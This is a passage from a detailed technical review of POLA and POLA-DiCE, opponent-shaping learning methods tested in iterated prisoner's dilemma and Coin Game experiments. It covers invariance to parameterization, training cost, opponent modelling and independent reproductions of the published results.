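Zhao and colleagues report the best settings they found for each method, judged by the share of runs that found tit-for-tat. They searched LOLA's learning rates step by step. Where every nearby setting scored zero, as on the mixed table, the scores gave little indication of which direction to search, so they could have missed a narrow range of settings that work. Also, with only 20 runs, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

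These limits don't undermine the main contrast, since a jump from 0.00 to 1.00 on the mixed table is much larger than the noise. However, Zhao and colleagues tuned η separately for each parameterization, so the experiment shows that outer POLA can find reciprocity under all three but not that the same settings work for all three.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from measuring distance between policies. According to the commands that Silent-Zebra lists, outer POLA made only two updates per run with plain tables and networks, and ten with mixed tables. LOLA made 30 updates on the plain table and 100 with networks, so outer POLA's two updates were large jumps.

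The penalty did little to restrain changes to the policy. On the plain table, β_out was 0.1, so moving all five probabilities from 0.5 to within 0.01 of certainty adds just 0.16 to the objective. By comparison, with γ = 0.96 and *f* = 1.33, the discounted return from mutual cooperation is 8.25 higher than from mutual defection. Much of the benefit might therefore come from the loop itself, which lets agent 1 optimise the shaped loss almost fully before the real opponent moves.

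One could test this by running the same loop with a penalty on distance between parameters. If that version also learned reciprocity on the mixed table, the repeated optimisation would be the main reason outer POLA learns it. Zhao and colleagues don't report such a run.

Outer POLA mostly succeeded on the mixed table even though the opponents still took their imagined steps through *M*₂. This suggests that the opponent's preconditioner wasn't LOLA's only obstacle there. So at least part of LOLA's trouble must come from agent 1's own update, either from the directions that *M*₁ favours or from stopping after a single gradient step.

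### One update from two sets of weights

The most direct test of invariance starts two networks with the same policy but different weights and applies one update to each. LOLA's update gave them very different policies. After one outer POLA update from the same start, their probabilities of cooperating following DD, DC, CD and CC were much closer together, though not identical.

One would expect a small difference, because the imagined step can still depend on the opponent's weights, and stopping the loop slightly short of the minimum leaves the result somewhat dependent on agent 1's own weights too.

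This test is easier than the learning experiment because the networks had only two hidden units and β_out was 5, compared with 0.13 for the networks that learned at *f* = 1.33. The stronger penalty keeps the new policy much closer to the old one. The result shows that the loop can remove most of LOLA's sensitivity in one small case, but it doesn't measure how much remains in the large updates that produced the learned policies.

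### Does it pay to defect against these policies?

Outer POLA's least convincing result at *f* = 1.33 is the network's 0.45 in CD. After cooperating and being defected on, the average agent cooperates again nearly half the time, whereas tit-for-tat never would. This leniency matters in practice if an opponent could profit from it.

Suppose two agents have just cooperated, and the opponent considers defecting once and then cooperating from then on. Take γ = 0.96, the discount factor Zhao and colleagues use in their longer-memory games, and treat the network's average policy as a single agent's policy.

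Defecting saves the opponent 1 − *f*/2 = 0.335 in the current round. In the next round, the agent cooperates with probability 0.446 instead of 0.989. Each act of cooperation by the agent is worth *f*/2 = 0.665 to the opponent, so after discounting this drop costs 0.347. Some of the damage persists, because the agent returns to cooperation with probability 0.85 if it has just defected on a cooperator, compared with 0.99 after mutual cooperation. The gap therefore shrinks to 14% of its size each round, and the total cost comes to

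$$\frac{0.96\times0.543\times0.665}{1-0.96\times0.14}\approx0.400.$$

The defection thus costs the opponent about 0.07 overall. Against tit-for-tat, the same defection would cost 0.30.

The network policy therefore barely deters defection. By the same calculation, defecting in any of the other states also lowers the opponent's return. When no single deviation from a plan increases the return, no longer sequence of deviations does either, so the opponent's best response to this average policy is to cooperate in every round.

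At lower factors, the deterrent fails. The table shows the opponent's net gain from one defection after mutual cooperation, calculated in the same way from the average policies. Positive numbers mean that defecting pays:

| Policy | *f* = 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (LOLA, plain table) | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.30 | −0.37 | −0.57 |
| Outer POLA, plain table | +0.15 | −0.13 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.59 |
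| Outer POLA, mixed table | – | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.43 |
| Outer POLA, network | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.37 |

The mixed table at *f* = 1.1 has no entry because that average policy doesn't sustain the mutual cooperation from which the calculation starts.

At *f* = 1.1, an opponent can earn even more by alternating between defection and cooperation. Against outer POLA's average plain-table policy, it would earn about 0.17 per round, compared with 0.10 for steady cooperation, while the outer POLA agent would lose about 0.05 per round. Outer POLA is weaker in this respect than LOLA on the plain table, whose tit-for-tat policy deters defection at every factor above 1.

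The success criterion misses the problem because it uses the same limit, 0.65, for every *f*. If we vary only the average network policy's probability of cooperating after being exploited, a single defection against it at *f* = 1.33 becomes profitable once that probability exceeds about 0.54. An agent at 0.64 could still meet the criterion, but an opponent would gain about 0.07 by defecting against it. At *f* = 1.1 the limit is far too high, since even an agent that otherwise plays tit-for-tat must cooperate less than 15% of the time after a defection to make defecting unprofitable.

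The condition on rewards is easier to justify, though the network policy only narrowly meets it. Two copies of the average policy at *f* = 1.33 would earn about 83% of the social optimum in discounted return. Most of the shortfall comes from the start, when each copy cooperates with probability 0.68, so both cooperate in only 46% of games.

All these calculations treat an average over 20 runs and both agents as one agent's policy, but the average may not describe any agent the runs produced. If half the agents cooperated with probability 0.25 after being exploited and half with probability 0.65, the average would still be 0.45, but the first group would firmly deter defection while the second would encourage it. In successful runs, at least, the 0.45 can't come from a mixture of strict tit-for-tat players and agents that always forgive, because the success criterion rules out probabilities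 above 0.65. Some leniency must therefore be common among the successful agents, unless many runs failed.

One possible reason for this leniency is that outer POLA has little incentive to change the response to CD. The policies started near 0.5, and the averages of 0.45 and 0.49 are still close to that. Once two agents cooperate reliably, they seldom reach CD, so the shaped loss is nearly flat in the CD logit. At β_out = 0.1, the penalty's gradient is at most 0.02 per logit. This is negligible in most states, but where the loss is flat it can be enough to keep a probability from changing. If this explanation is right, weighting the penalty by how often play visits each state would weaken its effect on CD, but it would also leave the agents' behaviour there less determined.

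## How does POLA-DiCE train recurrent policies from sampled play?

Outer POLA uses exact losses, which are practical to compute only because each agent remembers a single round. An agent that remembers the whole game can respond differently to every history of play. Each round has four possible outcomes, so by round 50 the previous 49 rounds could have produced 4⁴⁹ histories, or about 3 × 10²⁹, too many for a table of probabilities or a transition matrix. Zhao and colleagues therefore give each agent a recurrent network, which summarizes the history in a fixed number of values and updates them after every round. The agents estimate their losses from simulated games, and POLA-DiCE is the version of POLA that uses these estimates.

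Simulated games produce rewards, which are plain numbers that software can't differentiate. Ordinary policy-gradient methods get around this for a first derivative, but LOLA also has to differentiate the opponent's gradient with respect to agent 1's parameters. DiCE, an estimator from 2018, makes a sampled loss differentiable any number of times. It multiplies the reward in round *t* by

$$\exp\big(\tau_t-\bot(\tau_t)\big),$$

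where τ_t is the sum of the log-probabilities of all actions that both agents have taken so far, and ⊥ makes the software treat its argument as a constant. This factor always equals 1, so it leaves the estimated loss unchanged. Its derivative is the factor times ∇τ_t, which is what a policy gradient requires. Because the factor is still there after differentiation, the software can differentiate again and get a correct estimate of the second derivative, on average.

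These estimates are noisy, so Zhao and colleagues use a refinement called loaded DiCE. It replaces raw rewards with the difference between an agent's actual return and its expected return, which a second network, the critic, learns to predict. The critic also estimates the return from the rounds after a simulated game stops at round 50, which carry about 13% of the discounted weight at γ = 0.96.

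### The two loops

Agent 1 updates its policy as follows:

1. Copy agent 1's parameters. The copy is the candidate, θ¹″.
2. Copy the opponent's real parameters. This copy, θ²″, is the imagined opponent.
3. Simulate a batch of games between the two copies, and move the imagined opponent one gradient step down its own penalised loss. Do this *K* times.
4. Simulate another batch against the moved opponent, and take a gradient step on the candidate's penalised loss, differentiating through all *K* inner steps.
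5. Discard the imagined opponent and go back to step 2, until the candidate has taken *M* steps.

Agent 2 runs the same procedure with the roles swapped. The imagined opponent's penalised loss is

$$\hat L^2(\theta^{1\prime\prime},\theta^{2\prime\prime})+\frac{\beta_{\text{in}}}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}D\big(\pi_{\theta^2}(s)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta^{2\prime\prime}}(s)\big),$$

where *L̂*² is the sampled loss, *D* is the KL divergence and *S* is the set of states that occurred in the batch. The candidate's penalised loss has the same form, with agent 1's loss and β_out. Unlike outer POLA, POLA-DiCE penalises the imagined opponent's movement too, so it approximates both of the problems in ideal POLA. But it stops each loop after a fixed number of steps instead of waiting for it to converge.

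The penalty weights histories by how often they occur in the simulated games, because weighting all 10²⁹ equally is impractical. It therefore barely restricts changes in how the policy responds to rare histories. A recurrent network uses the same parameters for all histories, so an update that improves play after mutual cooperation can also change the response to a long run of defection while barely increasing the penalty.

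With *M* = 1 and both penalties set to zero, POLA-DiCE is LOLA-DiCE, the sampled version of LOLA. Setting *K* = 1 gives the usual single imagined step. When *M* and *K* are both 1, the penalties make no difference at any strength, because a KL penalty has no effect on the first step of a loop.

### What an update costs

In both of their experiments with recurrent networks, Zhao and colleagues used 2 inner steps, 200 outer steps and batches of 2,000 games, each 50 rounds long. Each outer step requires three batches, two for the inner steps and one for the outer step itself. One agent's update therefore takes

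$$200\times3\times2{,}000\times50=60{,}000{,}000$$

simulated rounds. A LOLA-DiCE update with one inner step takes two batches, or 200,000 rounds, which makes a POLA-DiCE update 300 times as expensive.

The totals for whole runs are much closer, because LOLA-DiCE makes many more updates. The table combines the published settings with the update counts in the commands Silent-Zebra lists. The last row is per agent.

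| | Dilemma, POLA-DiCE | Dilemma, LOLA-DiCE | Coin Game, POLA-DiCE | Coin Game, LOLA-DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner steps, *K* | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Outer steps, *M* | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 |
| β_in | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| β_out | 100 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Inner learning rate | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Updates | 101 | 20,001 | 251 | 50,001 |
| Outer steps in total | 20,200 | 20,001 | 50,200 | 50,001 |
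| Simulated rounds (billions) | 6.1 | 4.0 | 15.1 | 10.0 |

Zhao and colleagues plot their results against the total number of outer steps because agents keep these steps and discard the inner ones. On this measure, the two methods get equal training. If the plots counted simulated rounds instead, POLA-DiCE's curves would stretch by a factor of 1.5, but the same method would still do better. The plots don't show how often each agent responds to a real change in the other, which is after every outer step in LOLA-DiCE but only after every 200 in POLA-DiCE.

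On one Tesla T4 or P100 GPU, each seed took 8 to 10 hours in the dilemma and about 24 hours in the Coin Game.

### The dilemma with full history

In the first experiment, two agents play the contribution game at *f* = 1.33 and can base their actions on the whole history of play. Each network has an input layer of 64 units, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) that carries memory from one round to the next, and an output layer that gives the action probabilities. Each round, the network receives the same six numbers as the one-step-memory networks. Zhao and colleagues trained ten seeds with each method.

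POLA-DiCE agents learned to cooperate with each other almost all the time, and their average reward was close to the 0.33 per round that mutual cooperation gives. LOLA-DiCE agents sometimes learned reciprocity but often learned to always defect, so their average reward was low.

Agents that reciprocate and agents that always cooperate can both earn high rewards in self-play, so Zhao and colleagues also tested the learned policies against a fixed program that always defects. The best possible score against it is 0, which an agent gets by always defecting. An unconditional cooperator would lose 0.335 every round, while a tit-for-tat player would lose that amount only in the first round, or less than 0.01 per round over a 50-round game. POLA-DiCE agents scored close to 0, so they weren't cooperating unconditionally.

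Late in training, two agents that nearly always cooperate seldom encounter persistent defection, and the penalty does little to preserve their response to it. The agents still defected against the program, so their response to defection lasted through many updates made mostly on cooperative play.

But a policy that forgives too readily can easily pass the test against an unconditional defector. For example, after mutual cooperation, an opponent would gain 0.16 by defecting once against outer POLA's average network policy at *f* = 1.1. Yet this policy nearly stops cooperating after a few defections in a row, so it would lose only about 0.017 per round to an unconditional defector over 50 rounds. A harder test for POLA-DiCE would be an opponent trained to exploit it, or one that defected occasionally and cooperated long enough in between to restore mutual cooperation.

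After publication, Silent-Zebra fixed bugs in the code and reran the experiment. POLA-DiCE's results were comparable or slightly better, and LOLA-DiCE's were unaffected.

### The Coin Game

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents can cooperate by choosing a single action, but in the Coin Game they have to learn which behaviour amounts to cooperation. A red agent and a blue agent move around a 3 × 3 grid that always contains one coin, either red or blue. An agent collects the coin by stepping on it, and a coin of the other colour then appears. Any coin gives its collector 1 point, but if it has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points.

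An agent gains 1 point for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both agents chase every coin, each earns nothing on average, because it gains 1 point on half the coins and loses 2 points on the quarter that are its own colour but go to the other agent. If each agent takes only its own colour, both can earn up to 1/3 of a point per move. Since the colours alternate, the pair collects one coin every 1.5 moves at that rate.

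If both agents reach the coin at the same time, both collect it. An earlier implementation always gave ties to the red agent, and according to Zhao and colleagues, bugs like this one make the original LOLA results in the Coin Game irreproducible. Their LOLA baseline also uses DiCE, shorter games and a larger network with a different recurrent unit, so its failure here doesn't directly contradict earlier reports of success.

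The results followed the same pattern as in the dilemma, but the methods differed more. POLA-DiCE agents collected a higher proportion of coins in their own colour than LOLA-DiCE agents and scored close to the cooperative maximum. LOLA-DiCE agents soon learned to take every coin, and their training then became highly unstable.

Zhao and colleagues again tested for reciprocity with a fixed opponent, this time one that takes the shortest path to every coin. An agent that also chases every coin can expect to score about 0 against it. An equally fast agent that kept to its own colour would lose at least a quarter of a point per coin on average, because it would lose points for each coin the opponent stole and steal none itself. POLA-DiCE agents scored close to 0, so they no longer kept to their own colour against an opponent that took both.

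In the Coin Game, each agent has to infer the other's intentions from its movements, because no input tells it whether the other has just cooperated. The Coin Game results are therefore better evidence than the prisoner's dilemma results that POLA-DiCE can learn reciprocity in a network. However, the grid has only nine cells, and both methods simulate the game with full knowledge of its rules. Independent evidence is also limited. Lee and colleagues reproduced outer POLA with tabular policies but did not include POLA in their Coin Game tournament.

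### Sensitivity and attempts to cut the cost

In the prisoner's dilemma, Zhao and colleagues got similar results with the outer penalty β_out at 30, 100 and 200, but the results were more sensitive to β_in and the inner learning rate. They suspect that fewer than 200 outer steps would also work.

This sensitivity suggests that the inner loop stops well short of the minimum. The exact solution to the opponent's problem depends on β_in but not on the learning rate, so if two inner steps were enough to reach it, modest changes to the learning rate would make no difference.

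A simplified calculation shows how far the two steps might get. Suppose the opponent's loss has a constant slope along some direction in its parameters, and the KL penalty there is β_in*h*/2 times the squared distance moved. The number *h* measures how strongly movement in that direction changes the policy. After *K* steps of size α₂, the imagined opponent has covered a fraction

$$1-(1-\alpha_2\beta_{\text{in}}h)^K$$

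of the distance to the minimum. In the dilemma, α₂β_in is 0.05 and *K* is 2. The fraction is about 10% if *h* = 1 and 75% if *h* = 10. In directions with a small *h*, the imagined opponent therefore takes what amounts to two ordinary gradient steps, whose effect on its policy depends on the parameterization much as in LOLA.

Zhao and colleagues expect that more inner steps would reduce the sensitivity. But agent 1 has to keep every inner step in memory to differentiate through it, so more steps mean smaller batches and noisier gradients. The Coin Game commands that Silent-Zebra revised in July 2023 use four inner steps instead of two, but halve the batch to 1,000 games and the inner learning rate to 0.01. Each update then takes 50 million simulated moves.

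Another way to reduce the number of simulated rounds is to train on the same games several times, as PPO does. Zhao and colleagues wrote a version of POLA-DiCE that replaces the log-probabilities in DiCE with ratios of new to old probabilities, so that an agent can take several steps on one batch. When *K* = 2, reusing games in the inner loop saves one batch in three, which would reduce an update to 40 million rounds. Reusing them in the outer loop would save far more, because an update would need only 300,000 rounds if all 200 outer steps could share the first step's three batches.

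Reusing games in the outer loop made agents learn reciprocity much less consistently. Zhao and colleagues note that reuse can work only if the higher-order gradients from the first batch remain accurate as the policy changes. Long games make this difficult. If a new candidate policy makes each of an agent's 50 actions 5% more likely, the whole sequence becomes more than 11 times as likely, so old games quickly stop representing how the agent plays. Simulating new games every few outer steps might work as a compromise, but Zhao and colleagues leave that to future work.

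"Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness" also describes a version for more than two agents but does not test it. Agent 1 runs a separate inner loop for each of the other agents, and each imagined opponent treats the remaining agents as fixed. With *N* agents and *K* inner steps per opponent, an outer step takes *K*(*N* − 1) + 1 batches. Five agents and two inner steps would require nine batches, so each agent's update would take 180 million simulated rounds at the same batch size.

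### Invariance or more optimisation?

POLA-DiCE clearly learned reciprocity more reliably than LOLA-DiCE in both games, but it is much less clear that this was because its updates depend less on parameterization. The two methods differ both in their penalties and in how long an agent optimises its policy before the other agent's real policy changes.

Some other differences are easier to rule out. LOLA-DiCE took nearly as many outer steps in total, with the same outer learning rate and network architecture. Zhao and colleagues also tried eight inner learning rates for it in each game, including several close to the combined size of POLA-DiCE's two inner steps. They tried two inner steps and a few other outer learning rates too, but none of these changes made LOLA-DiCE learn reciprocity more consistently. They did little tuning of POLA-DiCE's settings in the dilemma, so unequal tuning probably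 isn't the explanation.

The longer optimisation could matter a great deal. As in outer POLA, an agent can correct a bad early step before the opponent's real policy changes, which a LOLA-DiCE agent can't do. A POLA-DiCE agent also uses a fresh batch of games for each of its 200 outer steps, so errors in individual gradients may cancel. Neither benefit requires a penalty on distance between policies.

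Zhao and colleagues found that adding outer steps helped more than adding inner steps. This fits the idea that longer optimisation matters but doesn't establish it, because outer steps also bring agent 1 closer to the minimum of its proximal problem, which makes its own update less dependent on its parameterization.

The outer penalty is strong enough to matter in POLA-DiCE, where β_out is 100. In outer POLA on plain tables, β_out was 0.1, and the penalty barely restrained the policy. Over 50 discounted rounds, the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection is worth about 7.2 to each agent. A gain of that size would offset the penalty for moving the probabilities in all visited states from 0.5 to about 0.68, but no further. Even at β_out = 30, the limit is about 0.81. The penalty therefore spreads a large change in policy over several updates, and the other agent can adjust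 in between.

But penalizing changes in policy may help for reasons unrelated to invariance. Methods such as TRPO limit these changes partly to keep training stable, and LOLA-DiCE's training in the Coin Game was very unstable. A penalty on distance between parameters might also stabilize learning, even though the update would still depend on parameterization.

Zhao and colleagues report no run that changes one factor at a time, so their experiments can't separate these explanations. The most useful extra run would be POLA-DiCE with 200 outer steps and both penalties set to zero. If it learned reciprocity as often as the full method, longer optimisation would be enough to explain the improvement. If it failed, a second run with a penalty on parameter distance, tuned to allow equally large changes in policy, would show whether the kind of distance matters. Keeping the penalties but taking only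 one step in each loop wouldn't work as the opposite test, because the penalties have no effect on the first step.

The case for invariance is weakest for the imagined opponent, because the recurrent agents use only two inner steps. In a separate test with exact losses and five-state policies, Zhao and colleagues used 100 to 200 inner steps and noted that even this was too few for full invariance. Both methods also take their outer steps with Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size. This rescaling also depends on the choice of parameters, so agent 1's own step is invariant only to the extent that its outer loop converges.

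Neither experiment measures invariance directly, because all the agents share one architecture and start from random weights. A direct test would give two recurrent networks the same policy but different weights, apply one POLA-DiCE update to each, and compare their action probabilities over a range of histories. Zhao and colleagues made that comparison only for outer POLA, on networks with two hidden units and one round of memory.

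## What happens when the opponent's parameters are hidden?

LOLA and POLA both start an update by copying the opponent's parameters, but most agents would see only what their opponents do. Such an agent has to fit an opponent model, a policy that predicts the observed actions, and use the model's parameters instead of the real ones. It also has to choose the model's form, such as a table or a network. LOLA's update depends on that choice, and the agent can't tell from the observed actions which form is right.

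### Why the data do not determine LOLA's update

Suppose the opponent cooperates half the time in every state of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A model whose parameters are the logits can match this behaviour exactly, and so can one whose parameters are half the logits. No amount of data could distinguish these models, because they both assign the same probability to any given game. Yet with η = 0.5, as calculated earlier, LOLA moves an agent that also cooperates half the time towards plain defection with the first model and towards rewarding the opponent's cooperation with the second. Zhao and colleagues therefore call LOLA "ill-specified" when agents have to model their opponents.

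When the opponent's parameters are hidden, LOLA also loses its one advantage over ideal POLA, which is that it accurately predicts a gradient learner's next step. If the agent fits a model of the opponent, the preconditioner *M*₂ describes how that model would change, and this matches how the opponent would change only if the agent happens to guess the right parameterization.

Knowing the opponent's network architecture wouldn't be enough, because an agent can't recover a network's exact weights from its behaviour, as Foerster and colleagues noted. Rescaled weights can give the same policy but a different *M*₂, and the fitted model's weights depend on its starting weights and the fitting procedure.

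Ideal POLA gives the same update for every model that represents the same policy, provided the models can also represent the same alternative policies. An agent could therefore choose whichever model is easiest to fit.

The form of the opponent model can still affect which policy the agent infers. Suppose the opponent plays soft tit-for-tat, with logits of 2 in DC, −2 in CD and 2 in CC, and the agent has never seen it in DD. A table whose logits started at 0 still predicts cooperation in DD with probability 0.5. A network without a hidden layer must satisfy DD + CC = DC + CD, so once it fits the other three states it predicts a logit of −2, or a probability of 0.12. Even ideal POLA would respond differently to these two policies, because its invariance covers only the update that follows the fit.

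### Fitting the model and using it

Foerster and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both treat fitting as supervised learning, with the situation as the input and the opponent's action as the correct answer. The best parameters are those that make the observed actions most likely:

$$\hat\theta^2=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a^2_t\mid s_t),$$

where *a*²ₜ is the opponent's action in round *t* and *s*ₜ is the state in which it acted. The opponent is learning too, so old observations go out of date. Both papers therefore keep the existing model and adjust it to new data instead of fitting a new one each time.

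With a fitted model, a POLA-DiCE agent alternates between real and simulated play:

1. The two agents play real games without changing their policies.
2. Each agent adjusts its opponent model to the actions it has just observed.
3. Each agent runs the usual inner and outer loops in a simulator, starting the imagined opponent from the model's parameters.
4. Both agents adopt their new policies and return to real play.

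In the experiments with recurrent networks, step 1 uses 200 batches of 2,000 games, each 50 rounds long. The agent observes 20 million rounds before every update, while the opponent's policy stays fixed. This leaves little sampling noise in common situations, but few real opponents would keep their policies fixed for that long.

The agent needs to know the opponent's payoffs as well as its actions, because the imagined opponent lowers its own loss. Zhao and colleagues train a critic for the opponent on the opponent's actual rewards. They also assume the agent knows the environment's rules in full, which it needs for the simulator, but note that a learned model of the environment could replace them.

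Finally, the agent has to assume the opponent's learning rule and speed, because the fitting procedure estimates only how the opponent behaves now. The POLA entrant in Lee and colleagues' tournaments has similar requirements. It fits a model to observed actions but still uses both payoff matrices, exact values and an assumed naive step.

### Changing only the opponent model

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of the form of the opponent model in the one-step-memory dilemma at *f* = 1.33. Both agents stored their own policies in plain tables, and only their models of each other varied, being plain tables, neural networks or transformed tables.

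The transformed table differs from the mixed table described earlier in that the DD entry is the one that affects every state. The logit for DD is the DD entry itself, and the logit for each other state is that state's entry minus twice the DD entry.

The agents fitted their models as if they had unlimited data, which is equivalent to learning directly from the opponent's probabilities. This removes sampling noise, so the test shows how the methods use a model and not how well they cope with a poor one. The final probabilities of cooperating, averaged over runs and both agents, were:

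| Opponent model | Method | DD | DC | CD | CC | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | LOLA | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| | POLA | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Network | LOLA | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| | POLA | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Transformed table | LOLA | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| | POLA | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

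POLA learned reciprocity with all three models, while LOLA learned it with the plain table and the network but not with the transformed table. POLA's policies with the plain table and the network match to two decimal places in every state.

With the transformed table, LOLA ended at almost the same policy as naive learners did at this *f*, so the opponent model alone is enough to prevent reciprocity. LOLA agents that stored their own policies in mixed tables learned to cooperate only after being exploited. That habit doesn't appear here, so the agent's own table probably caused it.

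The imagined step can move the opponent model in the wrong direction. Against a coin-flipping agent, the opponent's gradient points towards defection in every state. Silent-Zebra's commands set η to 1 for LOLA with the transformed table. At that setting, the first imagined step lowers the model's probability of cooperating from 0.5 to about 0.003 in DC, CD and CC, but raises it to 0.94 in DD. The model therefore predicts that the opponent will usually cooperate after mutual defection. Against an opponent with those probabilities, an agent that always defected would earn about 0.32 per round, nearly as much as mutual cooperation would earn it.

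Changing η wouldn't correct this prediction. With η = 0.26, the logits for DC, CD and CC would move as far as they do with the plain table at η = 3, but the DD logit would still rise.

### What the test shows about invariance

This is the clearest evidence that POLA's advantage can come from its imagined opponent. In the commands, both methods make 50 updates, each with a single outer step of size 1, so the agent's own penalty has no effect. Neither method gets extra steps to optimise its policy before the other agent changes, so the result can't be explained by the longer outer loop that complicates the comparison in the other experiments.

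The settings also support the claim that POLA depends less on the form of the model. LOLA used a different η for each form: 3 for the plain table, 0.2 for the network and 1 for the transformed table. POLA used β_in = 3 for all three. Its inner step size varied, and it took 100 inner steps with the plain table and the network but 200 with the transformed table. Those differences wouldn't matter if the inner loop fully converged.

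The formula for the inner loop's progress suggests that these loops still fall short of full invariance in one direction of the transformed table, where the DD logit moves almost alone. Near a coin-flipping policy, if the opponent's loss has a constant slope, 100 steps cover about 95% of the distance to the minimum in the plain table. In the transformed table, 200 steps cover at least 99% in most directions, but only about 22% in this slowest one. That may be why POLA's policy with the transformed table differs from the other two, with 0.12 in DD and 0.85 at the start.

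In this test, LOLA with a network model of the opponent ended slightly closer to tit-for-tat than POLA did. This weakens the case for POLA, because an agent would normally use a network to model a complicated opponent and would not choose the transformed table.

Zhao and colleagues believe that the opponent's step is less sensitive to parameterization than the agent's own. The imagined opponent usually just moves towards defection in every state, while the agent has to learn reciprocity, which requires second-order gradients.

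Weight sharing in networks supports this explanation. The logits of states that share weights tend to move together, which helps when all the opponent's logits should fall. An agent learning reciprocity has to raise some logits and lower others, and shared weights make this harder. In the transformed table, by contrast, the push towards defection makes the opponent cooperate more in DD, so even the simple step of lowering every logit fails.

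A comparison with the earlier results also suggests that LOLA's trouble with networks came mainly from the agent's own update. When both agents used networks for their own policies at *f* = 1.33, LOLA's average probability of continuing mutual cooperation was 0.41. When they used tables for their policies and networks for the opponent models, it was 1.00. The comparison isn't exact, because the learning rates and the number of updates also changed. Opponent modelling makes LOLA's update ambiguous in principle, but with a tuned η the ambiguity did no visible harm in the most realistic case tested.

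But η has to be tuned, and the network needed a value one-fifteenth as large as the plain table did. An agent that meets an unfamiliar opponent may have no practice runs for finding a suitable value.

### Fitted models with recurrent networks

In the full-history dilemma, POLA-DiCE agents with fitted models of their opponents behaved much like those that could access their opponents' real parameters, both with each other and against the program that always defects. The inner and outer loops used the same settings as before, so the only addition was 20 million observed rounds per update, on top of 60 million simulated ones.

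In the Coin Game, agents with fitted models also learned reciprocity, but cooperated slightly less than agents with full access. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the fitted models. They changed the inner loop for this experiment, and Silent-Zebra changed it again after fixing bugs in the code:

| Coin Game settings | Real parameters, 2022 | Fitted model, 2022 | Fitted model, July 2023 |
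|---|---|---|---|
| Inner steps | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| β_in | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Inner learning rate | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Games per batch | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Simulated moves per update (millions) | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| Observed moves per update (millions) | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Zhao and colleagues say that the extra inner steps and the stronger penalty make the update less dependent on the model's parameters, which helps in this game. In a direction where *h*, the sensitivity of the policy to its parameters, is 1, the settings in the three columns move the policy about 19%, 34% and 62% of the way to the inner minimum. Silent-Zebra reports that the corrected code with the 2023 settings gave better results for fitted models than those in the paper. Because the code and the settings changed together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from greater invariance.

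In the 2022 experiments, Zhao and colleagues tried a few settings with more than four inner steps, but these didn't produce reciprocity more consistently. They suspect this was because these settings required smaller batches.

Foerster and colleagues had found a larger drop in performance with LOLA in their version of the Coin Game. Agents that knew each other's parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, and agents with fitted models did so about 60% of the time. Collecting coins indiscriminately would give 50%. They attributed the drop to noise in the fitted parameters, which makes LOLA's gradients more variable and less accurate. The bugs in that version of the game make these figures a weak baseline.

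Neither recurrent experiment includes LOLA-DiCE with a fitted model. LOLA-DiCE already did poorly there with the opponent's real parameters, so a fitted model probably wouldn't have helped. But without that comparison, the results can't show whether POLA loses less than LOLA when parameters are hidden.

In the experiments, the model also always has the same architecture as the opponent's real network, so it can represent the opponent's policy. This might not be true of a model of an unfamiliar opponent. Even with the right architecture, a model's predictions are guesses in situations that real play rarely reaches. Once two agents cooperate reliably, for example, their games contain little evidence of how either would respond to a long run of defection. The outer penalty may help here because it keeps the agent's candidate policy close to the one that produced the data, a benefit unrelated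 to invariance.

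## Does POLA's reciprocity hold up against other opponents and independent tests?

Zhao and colleagues tested trained POLA agents only against other POLA agents and against programs that always defect. Whether POLA's reciprocity holds up more widely depends on four claims. The evidence supports the first, that other researchers can reproduce the published results. It is mixed on the second, that POLA agents cooperate with each other in fresh training runs. It mostly goes against the other two, that opponents can't profit by defecting against POLA agents and that all this carries over to new settings.

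### Do the published results reproduce?

Lee and colleagues compared their implementation of outer POLA with the original code, and the outputs agreed to within 10⁻⁹. The new implementation also reproduced the chart of how often each method finds tit-for-tat and a table of the learned policies. Outer POLA uses exact losses, so sampling noise can't obscure a discrepancy. Agreement this close makes it very unlikely that a coding error produced the published results. The check used the original settings, so it doesn't test how much those results depend on tuning.

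Two later methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, did worse in the same study. Both influence an opponent using estimates of how much the opponent's actions are worth to it. LOQA learned its published policy in one of three training runs with the settings in its paper, and in none of three with the settings in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, but this result is hard to interpret. Its developers released no code for that experiment and didn't report the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild the method on LOQA's code and try two sets of payoffs.

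The comparison with LOQA and Advantage Alignment favours outer POLA, which looks unusually reliable beside them, because those two learn from sampled games and their results therefore vary more from run to run. A fair comparison would use POLA-DiCE, the sampled version of POLA, which Lee and colleagues didn't run. Evidence on POLA-DiCE comes from researchers who trained new agents with its released code to compare them with their own methods.

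### Do POLA agents cooperate with each other?

In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) trained six POLA agents in the Coin Game. These agents averaged 0.23 points per move against themselves. Two unconditional cooperators earn 0.34, and Zhao and colleagues had reported scores close to the maximum of 1/3.

Four of the six agents cooperated with themselves. The other two did not, and they exploited both unconditional cooperators and other POLA agents. If four agents earned 0.34 and two earned nothing, the average would be 0.23, so the shortfall in the average probably comes from two failed runs rather than partial cooperation in all six.

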